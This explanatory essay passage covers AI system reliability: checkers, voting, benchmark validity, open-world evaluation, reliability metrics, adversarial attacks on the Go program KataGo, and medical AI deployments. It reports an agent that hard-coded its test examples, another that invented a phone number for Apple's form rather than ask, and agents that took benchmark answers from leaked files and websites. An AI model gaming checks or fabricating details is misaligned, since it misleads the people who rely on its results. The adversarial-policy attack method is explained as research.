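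Improving one part of a machine learning system can make the whole system worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a "self-defeating improvement" as replacing a model with one that scores better on its own test, after which at least one of the models that depend on it does worse, even though all of them have been retrained. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike. A second model that uses those representations to identify breeds would then have less information to tell them apart. The researchers also produced the effect in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. A team that measures only the separate parts would count such a change as an improvement.

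The coupling can be as simple as sharing a prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) returned to the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An instruction to reason in structured steps produced the right answer in 20 of 20 trials when it was the only instruction. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in production, the same instruction produced the right answer in six of 20 trials with one prompt and in none with the other.

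Engineers can make the parts more independent. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers did this deliberately. They divided the sky into sectors, restricted how one sector hands an aircraft to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. The shop could similarly set a weekly limit on discounts, which would contain the long-run effect without anyone having to predict it. Such limits usually reduce efficiency somewhat, since designers often choose tight coupling to get more done.

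Adding backup parts, a different remedy, can make matters worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Measures that stand in for the goal

Simon's paper also uses the example of a safe to show how much a checker helps. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who can test only complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500.

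The click is useful because it happens only at the right setting. In open-ended work, the available signals usually accompany success but don't guarantee it. For example, the shop can count how many customers write back after a reply, assuming that satisfied customers won't need to. But a system that minimises this number could send replies so confusing that customers give up. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

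A milder version of the effect appears even when nobody is gaming the measure. Suppose the system drafts 100 replies and sends the one with the highest score, where the score is the reply's true quality plus an independent random error. If quality and error follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the winning score will average about 3.5 of those standard deviations above the mean, but only about 1.8 of them will come from quality. The rest will come from error, because choosing the highest score favours replies whose errors happen to raise it. The shop still gets a better reply, on average, than a random draft, so the measure remains useful, though it exaggerates the benefit. The confusing replies are a worse case because the system can raise their score without raising their quality.

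Imperfect checkers can still help a lot if the underlying system is good. Suppose a checker never rejects correct work but misses some mistakes, and the system retries each step until the checker passes it. The table shows the share of passed steps that are wrong.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Checker catches 90% of mistakes | Checker catches 99% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
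| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |

If a system gets 99% of steps right, a checker that catches nine in ten mistakes raises its chance of completing 1,000 steps from one in 23,000 to 36%. But if a system is right only one time in ten, nearly half of the steps the same checker passes are wrong, because each retry is another chance for a mistake to slip through. Repeated attempts can therefore make a weak system reliable only if the checker is almost perfect, which is sometimes possible in mathematics and programming.

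Building a good checker for other kinds of work takes a lot of effort. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Apodex Discovery*, tried to turn open-ended problems from science and industry into tasks that software can score. Ten researchers with doctorates spent two months surveying 561 industries, collected 423 valuable problems, and chose 20 of them for a first release. They rejected any question where success depended on unstructured expert judgement. They judged that, for the problems they worked on, building a faithful environment with a trustworthy hidden checker was at least as hard as the task itself. They did not measure this, but the details of their work make it plausible.

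One of their tasks is to design the protein shell of a virus that delivers gene therapy. The real goal is a shell that is easy to manufacture, avoids the patient's immune system and reaches the right tissue. Software cannot observe these properties, so the checker may have to use laboratory measurements of whether a shell packages its genome properly. Other tasks ask an AI to assemble training data for a language model, and the easiest way to score well is to slip the hidden test questions into the data. The researchers wrote checks for leaked questions, which disqualify an attempt outright.

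They also tried judging how an agent worked instead of what it produced, which is sometimes the only option when the true result will take years. A panel of AI judges scored the record of each attempt without seeing the outcome. Across 409 attempts, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the outcome scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the virus shells, the correlation was only 0.24. These scores can help find careless work, but their correlation with outcomes is too weak to use them to choose a design.

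The effort of building a checker matters less when people can use it many times. A checker that takes as much effort to build as one task makes little sense for a single business plan but a lot of sense for 10,000 insurance claims. A team can also automate checks for some properties of an output and leave the rest to a person. Software can confirm that a refund went to the right account even if only a manager can judge whether it was fair.

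### Votes for the wrong answer

MAKER could do without a checker because the right move was nearly always the most common answer. On a step where the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, voting lowers accuracy, and requiring a larger lead makes the system choose the wrong answer more consistently. A required lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten only 1.7%.

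A good average score can hide steps of this sort. Suppose the shop's model gets 99% of ordinary emails right and 40% of unusual ones, and 5% of emails are unusual. Its average accuracy is 96%. An engineer who puts that average into the voting formula with a lead of three would expect about one mistake in 14,000 emails. The real rate is about one in 26, barely better than the one in 25 the model gets without voting. Raising the lead to ten increases the error rate to one in 20. Nearly all the mistakes are in the unusual emails, where voting usually selects the wrong reply.

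The car-wash results suggest that such steps exist in practice. If a model is wrong on every attempt, a majority vote among its answers will also be wrong. Using several companies' models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Wu, Xue and colleagues found that eight of their 12 models avoided fewer than 30% of the traps. They had chosen the questions by testing them on one model as the solver, so the other models' failures show that the weaknesses were at least partly shared.

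Different approaches to the same step are often more useful than more votes. For example, the structured prompt raised one model's success rate on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%, at which point voting would help again. But someone had to know the right answer to notice that the plain prompt was failing. A company can find shared mistakes by having people check a sample of unanimous decisions, which a voting system would otherwise treat as its safest.

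### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Statistical methods can estimate the chance of encountering a new kind of case. I. J. Good published one such method, the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose the shop has sorted 10,000 past requests by kind, and 400 kinds appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next request is of a new kind is then about 400/10,000, or 4%.

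A request picked at random from the 10,000 has a 4% chance of being of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 9,999, because 400 of the requests were the only one of their kind. The next request to arrive is in nearly the same position, so it has about a 4% chance of being of a new kind. At 200 emails a day, the shop should expect about eight a day of kinds it has never received before.

The estimate depends on how finely the shop sorts its requests. If it treats every complaint about a parcel as one kind, there will be fewer new kinds, but each will cover a wider range of problems. Collecting more requests usually lowers the estimate. When many kinds are rare, it falls slowly, because a larger sample also turns up more kinds that appear only once.

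When a system has passed every test, we can still estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A thousand perfect replies put the limit at 0.3%, which would still allow four bad replies a week at the shop. To lower the limit to one in a million, the shop would need three million perfect replies. For the same reason, establishing the safety of driverless cars by counting miles is slow.

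Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. The car-wash experiments show how badly this assumption can fail. After passing its first 20 trials, the structured instruction passed 100 more, which by the rule of three put its failure rate below 3%. Yet the longer prompts had produced failure rates of 70% and 100%. The bound was correct only for one question with one short prompt.

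An open environment changes in similar ways. The shop may start selling furniture, or a rival may close and thousands of its customers, who have different habits, may come to the shop. Fraudsters are harder to handle because they look for requests that the system handles badly and then send more of them. Regular re-estimation can keep up with gradual changes but cannot warn of a sudden one, and an attacker may do the damage before the statistics change.

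### Stopping or asking

A system does not have to foresee every case if it can recognise an unfamiliar one and then stop or ask someone. This is the most practical way to handle an incomplete list of cases, and human organisations depend on it. A new clerk in the shop does not need instructions for every possible email if he knows when to fetch the manager.

The basic rule is to ask when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of asking. If a bad reply costs the shop £50 on average and a manager's answer costs £2, the system should ask whenever its chance of a mistake is above 4%. To apply this rule, the system needs a reasonable estimate of that chance, and today's agents are poor at predicting their own failures.

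Separate software can look for unusual requests instead. Suppose it catches 90% of the eight unfamiliar emails that arrive each day and mistakenly flags 5% of the familiar ones. Staff would receive about 17 emails a day instead of 200, and the software would miss five or six unfamiliar ones a week. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a shop, but a hospital would have to consider what harm the missed emails could cause.

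Detection works best when a case looks strange. MYCIN could report an unknown bacterium, but its cholera patient looked like any other patient. The car-wash question also describes an everyday situation in familiar words. A detector that compares new requests with old ones would probably accept both.

The system must also act on what it notices. In the tests by Wu, Xue and colleagues, GLM-5.1 recognised that the task was impossible but carried on anyway in 44% of all cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. An engineer can reduce this risk by using ordinary code to block a flagged refund until a person approves it. This works only if the model or another detector raises the flag.

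Finally, stopping must be safe. Dulac and colleagues point out that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In wartime, the same delay may endanger the people relying on those aircraft. The Mars lander could not pause above the surface to wait for instructions from Earth, and Dennett's last robot shows that deliberation can itself be fatal. In more routine work, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started.

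Designers can make stopping safer by having the agent work on a copy, or by arranging the job so that the agent can undo every step before the last. They can also prepare for harm without knowing its cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink. A low daily cap on refunds would similarly limit the shop's losses, even if the system failed to detect a problem.

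## Do test scores show how a system will perform in the open?

Companies usually choose an AI system by its test scores because they can't watch it do the real job first. How much they can learn from the scores depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving exam has high construct validity as a test of knowing road signs but low validity as a test of parking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, warns that a high score on a language model benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

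Validity is harder to achieve in open environments because benchmark writers have to list situations and define how to measure success, and they can do this for only part of the job. A benchmark for the shop's email system might contain 500 old messages with approved replies. It would measure how well the system handles those messages, but the manager would have to guess how well it handles others.

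### Why scores can be too high

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Developers now improve models largely by having them attempt tasks that software can score, and Harbor, a leading platform for running tests, is also a training platform. A model may therefore improve faster at tasks that resemble benchmarks than at other work, even if it never sees the test questions.

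Sometimes a system sees the answers to a test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of its own set-up for GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. The audit found three leaks: the correct answers were in a folder the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents had gone straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers.

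A scoring rule can also reward behaviour that would do harm in use. On a multiple-choice medical exam with no penalty for mistakes, a model scores best by always guessing, because a blank answer earns nothing. A doctor would rather see "I don't know" than a guess. Automatic scoring can also leave much of the work unchecked. Kapoor and colleagues cite a METR study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, in which project maintainers would have rejected many of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

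Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measured how far success on a few examples carries over to the rest of a job. They asked AI coding agents to build other agents for work such as translating scientific PDFs or repairing software. Each builder received a written requirement and two example cases, on which it could test its agent while building it. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the builder had not seen. In 11 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, and one builder had written the two examples into the code.

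The gap has several causes. The researchers traced runs on unseen cases across all the attempts to build from scratch, and 58% of those runs failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Reading the code would not have revealed these failures. Excluding the weakest builder, an AI reviewer gave an average of 44.2 points to the code of agents that scored zero and 45.8 to the code of the others.

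The unseen cases also tested parts of the requirement that the examples left out, so some of the drop reflects a broader test. That explanation largely doesn't apply to a separate group of five tasks, in which the builder had to improve a working agent and the examples and unseen cases came from the same pool. The agents gained 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the unseen cases. On one task, a builder sorted requests by keyword and wrote a plan for each kind in the examples. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the unseen cases.

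More examples helped only up to a point. On PDF translation, agents built without examples averaged zero, those built with two averaged 34.3, and those built with four averaged 33.2, although these averages come from only three builds each. Results also varied widely between builds. When GPT-5.6 Sol added the same features to a tutoring program three times, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

The builders in the main comparison predate GPT-6, so current models may do better. But a shop manager who tests a new email system on a few messages is in the same position as these builders' customers. If the developer used those messages to build the system, a perfect result is weak evidence that it will handle new ones well.

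### Why scores can be too low

A benchmark can also hide a real ability. An agent that could book a flight may fail the test because the website requires proof that the user is human, limits how many requests the agent can send, or has a menu it cannot click. If the tester counts this as a failure to book flights, the score understates what the agent could do with slightly better access.

The scaffold can have a similar effect. The researchers who run Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with their own scaffold. The same model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, especially after the researchers corrected some grading errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved.

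Benchmarks also leave out the hardest work because it costs too much to test. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Nobody will repeat that for hundreds of tasks and every new model. Benchmarks therefore use mostly cheaper tasks and report average results, but early warning of what AI will soon be able to do requires knowing the best result an agent can achieve with a large budget and some help.

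### Testing an agent on one real job

Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding a different kind of test, which they call an open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one or a few long, real tasks and judge it mainly by reading closely what it did. They describe the method along five dimensions:

1. Openness: the test takes place among live users, services or platforms.
2. Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
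3. Number of tasks: there are few enough for researchers to study each one in detail.
4. Human intervention: people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
5. Method of evaluation: the result comes mainly from the record of the agent's actions, with less weight on a single average score.

A test does not need all five. Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game. The game ran inside a closed program, but the experiment qualified because it was a single long task that people judged by watching. Their term "open-world" therefore describes a way of testing that can be used in a bounded environment.

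In the first CRUX experiment, researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easier than the rest of the task, which included obtaining signing certificates, putting a privacy policy on a public web page, completing Apple's questionnaires and getting through a review that the agent could not control. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed. This setup took about eight hours of human work. They also did two dry runs, which stopped before submission.

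The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. The researchers judged four of these unavoidable, because Apple requires a person for some steps, such as approving a two-factor login, and because the scaffold crashed once. The fifth was the agent's fault. It could not find login details it had received earlier, and recovered only after asking for help.

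The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which nobody noticed at the time. The researchers had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number.

The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the scaffold to wake the agent every five minutes. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

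An ordinary benchmark could have scored this agent too low or too high. Without human help, the agent would have been stuck at the two-factor login and scored zero. Once the agent was past the login, a program that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a complete success, missing the invented phone number, a sound switch that did nothing and the formatting errors in the store's screenshot. Apple's reviewers approved the app despite these faults, so even their approval was a rough measure of quality.

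### What one success can prove

A single successful trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%, because an agent with a 5% success rate would still pass one trial in 20. One success is enough to show that the job is possible, but a company that wants to publish 100 apps needs a much better estimate of how often the agent will succeed.

Single trials are also a poor way to compare models. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%. If each gets one attempt, they tie half the time, and the worse agent scores higher in 15% of comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method cannot rank models. They recommend reporting success rates over many attempts alongside the best result wherever the budget allows.

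Other weaknesses come from the open setting. Websites change, so nobody can repeat the test exactly, and an agent that takes it a year later may find an account of the first attempt online. Experts have to spend time judging the result, and they may miss things because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help makes it harder to say how much the agent achieved, so the researchers ask testers to document every intervention. In the CRUX experiment, Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so nobody learned how the agent would have handled a rejection.

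### Measuring reliability

Open-world evaluations are mainly useful for revealing capability. To measure reliability, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into four dimensions and defines 12 metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Main measurements |
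|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Results, actions and costs over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy after a change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Stated confidence compared with actual results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | An AI judge's reading of each run |

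The metric for consistent results shows how the researchers tried to separate reliability from accuracy. Let p be the share of runs in which an agent completes a particular task. If the results are scored as 1 for success and 0 for failure, their variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

C = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

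The researchers then average C over all the tasks. With five runs per task, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their runs. The first always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in three of five runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it can do, but it couldn't rely on the second agent for any of the ten.

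The formula gives five failures the same score as five successes. In the Princeton tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7% of its runs but had the fifth-highest score for consistent results. Using five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time will sometimes get the same result in four or five runs. Such an agent would score 0.2 on average when it should score zero.

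Predictability matters for the rule that a system should ask when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the shop's system reports 90% confidence in every reply and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its success rate, but the manager can't tell which replies to check. To help with that, the system needs good discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

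### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers by changing records in a database. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents were markedly more accurate on the corrected set, so the original set, like some other benchmarks, had understated their ability.

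Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, renamed fields, changed date formats, and made about one in five tool calls fail. Agents usually coped well with the failures and the new formats. Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may run a different search. This weakness is worrying for the shop because real customers phrase the same request in different ways.

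Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated on both tests, but their discrimination stalled or worsened on GAIA. The average excludes safety so that good behaviour elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke rules less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most frequent violation on τ-bench.

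Results from τ-bench and GAIA, with only one scaffold for each, cannot show whether agents are unreliable because tasks are open or for other reasons. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and records may make consistent behaviour easier, but they caution that the difficulty of the tests or the way they ran them may also have contributed. GAIA is also only partly open, because each question has a single correct answer even though nobody can list what an agent will find on the web.

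The word "barely" also depends partly on the scale. Averaged over both tests in the tracker, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80%, and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. The most reliable agent fell 0.13 short of a perfect score and the least reliable fell 0.31 short, which is a substantial difference. The flat trend on GAIA is stronger evidence of a lag than the narrow range of the combined scores.

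One objection is that reliability will take care of itself, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. The researchers reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that people keep writing harder tests as models improve. Their formula shows how quickly the objection gains force:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible consistency of results |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
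| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Two agents with 80% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency, but there is almost no room for such a difference at 99%, so agents do eventually become consistent as they become more capable. High accuracy does not guarantee that the remaining failures will be mild or predictable, and an agent that scores 99% on a benchmark may be much less accurate in the open.

### Results for newer models

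The tracker's newest model dates from May 2026, and researchers have not yet applied the full set of metrics to models released since. But several groups have measured how consistent newer models' results are by running them repeatedly on the same tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each one 20 times. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) had agents attempt each auditing task eight times. The last column shows the share of tasks that the agent completed in every run.

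| Test | Model | Average run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Audits, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Audits, 8 runs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| Audits, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |

Progress on the business tasks was fast. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32% and completed only about 15% of tasks on every attempt. Opus 5 doubled the average and tripled the share of tasks completed on every attempt. Some of the gain in consistency follows automatically from higher accuracy, but a business would still notice it.

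GPT-6 Astra was nearly as reliable as Opus 5 on business tasks despite a lower average score, but it was much less reliable than the Claude models on audits. A reliability score therefore applies to a model on a particular kind of work. The gap between capability and reliability can also be very large. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed 93.9% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs, but only 17.6% in all 20.

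If every audit were equally hard for Opus 5.5, it would succeed in all eight runs on about 5% of them. The actual figure is 44%, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. A company with a fixed list of jobs could find the ones the agent always completes and keep the others for people. This works less well in an open environment, where many of next month's tasks will not be on the list. Even 20 successes in 20 runs of one task are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%, by the rule of three.

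Models with equal scores can also fail on different tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on software for managing customer records. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each completed 451 of its 555 tasks. All three failed on the same 34 tasks, and at least one failed on 181. The overlaps between pairs of models imply that at least two failed on 97 tasks. A majority vote would have failed on at least those 97, hardly better than the 104 failures of each model alone. A perfect checker, able to pick a correct result whenever at least one model produced one, would have failed on only 34.

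The best model to buy can depend on whether the buyer has such a checker. Each model had five runs at each difficult programming task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 on only 9. A team that can test several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus 5.5, while one that has to accept the first attempt might choose GPT-6 Astra.

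A system that answers a question correctly may still get variants of it wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort answered 91.2% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Its score fell to 63.0% when success required a correct answer every time across variants of the same question. Gemini 4 Neon's score fell less, from 96.9% to 86.8%.

A model's behaviour may also change after a company has tested it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on 30 engineering problems with flaws that made them unsolvable. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The researchers could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether three runs had been too few to show its normal variation. The shop could guard against both by keeping a set of difficult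 emails with known good replies and running them through the system every week.

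## Are specialised systems more reliable than general ones?

The developers of a specialised system can concentrate all their training and testing on one job. Go is nearly ideal for this approach because it is a bounded environment, a program can score any finished game, and developers can generate as much practice as they can pay for. Yet even the best Go programs have turned out to have serious weaknesses.

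### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. Go programs usually learn by playing copies of themselves, but the adversary played a fixed version of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It planned ahead by using KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. On the board, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

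Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary found positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures all of it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of the time. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

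Amateurs can beat this adversary, because it is bad at Go in general. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position the program misjudges. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer, and have beaten several other superhuman programs this way.

Ordinary opponents rarely create such positions, so KataGo's excellent record against them did not reveal the weakness. Go also has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to test. If KataGo won 10,000 normal games in a row, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.03%, but that bound would apply only to opponents like those in the test, not to someone who knew about the ring.

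*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start some training games from hand-written ring positions. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary, but after the researchers gave that adversary some more training against it, the adversary won 92% of games. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the vulnerability.

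New attacks defeated all three. The table gives results against programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Win rate of a new attack |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against attacks it had trained on. One of the new attacks won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. A developer can therefore fix each weakness once somebody finds it. But the fix may not cover a slightly different ring, although people who understand one ring can easily deal with the others.

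Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that faces only opponents that play the way it does has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. That seems right for jobs that attract attackers, such as approving refunds. Where nobody is trying to make the system fail, its average performance is a better guide to reliability.

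### Reading mammograms

Breast screening suits a narrow system. Every examination produces the same kind of image, the question is always whether it might show cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes. There is also no adversary designing tumours to escape detection. In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram, which takes a lot of radiologists' time.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. It also sorted the scans into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, so a radiologist still read every scan, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*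 explains.

In a mammography trial, screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm either way. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists with AI support.

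The trial's main measure was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups of this size, so the trial shows that AI support was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

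The rise in detection is much clearer than the fall in interval cancers. The percentages above imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. It will take longer to establish whether the AI saves lives.

This is still unusually good evidence for an AI system, because the trial measured what happened to real patients in normal screening. But the trial tested only one AI product, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. A clinic with different machines or less experienced staff would need to check whether the results apply there.

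### When the hospital differs from the test

A narrow medical system can do much worse outside the setting where its makers tested it. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sold an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the alarm against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

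A common measure for such an alarm is how often it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the threshold the hospital used, the alarm went off in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The alarm identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

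One cause seems to have been that the alarm partly detected what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they suspect an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this idea at the same hospital. An alarm is most useful early, but this one performed worse on early scores. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, and 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

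Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. It relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more standard definition of sepsis, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. Retraining makes the system even narrower by limiting it to one hospital, so results from one hospital are weaker evidence of how well it will work at another.

Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, failed in a different way. In earlier tests on photographs of the retina, its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) followed its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the tool rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too low in quality. Nurses often took the photographs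 in rooms they could not darken properly. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from about 200 to 100.

The tool gave no result for images it might get wrong, as a cautious system should. But the clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist, which could mean another journey and another day off work, even when the nurse could see that the eye was probably healthy. Google's earlier accuracy figures did not include this burden on patients.

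Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) got much better results when they later tested the tool on more than 7,000 patients at nine Thai clinics. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The earlier problems came mostly from lighting, internet connections and referral rules, which people can improve without making the AI more general.

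### Recommending a cancer treatment

IBM's Watson for Oncology had a much more open-ended task. It used a cancer patient's details to recommend treatments, ranking them with advice from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. A mammogram has a fixed format, but a treatment decision may depend on the patient's other illnesses, which drugs the hospital can get, what the patient can afford and which side effects they will accept. New trials also keep changing which treatment is best.

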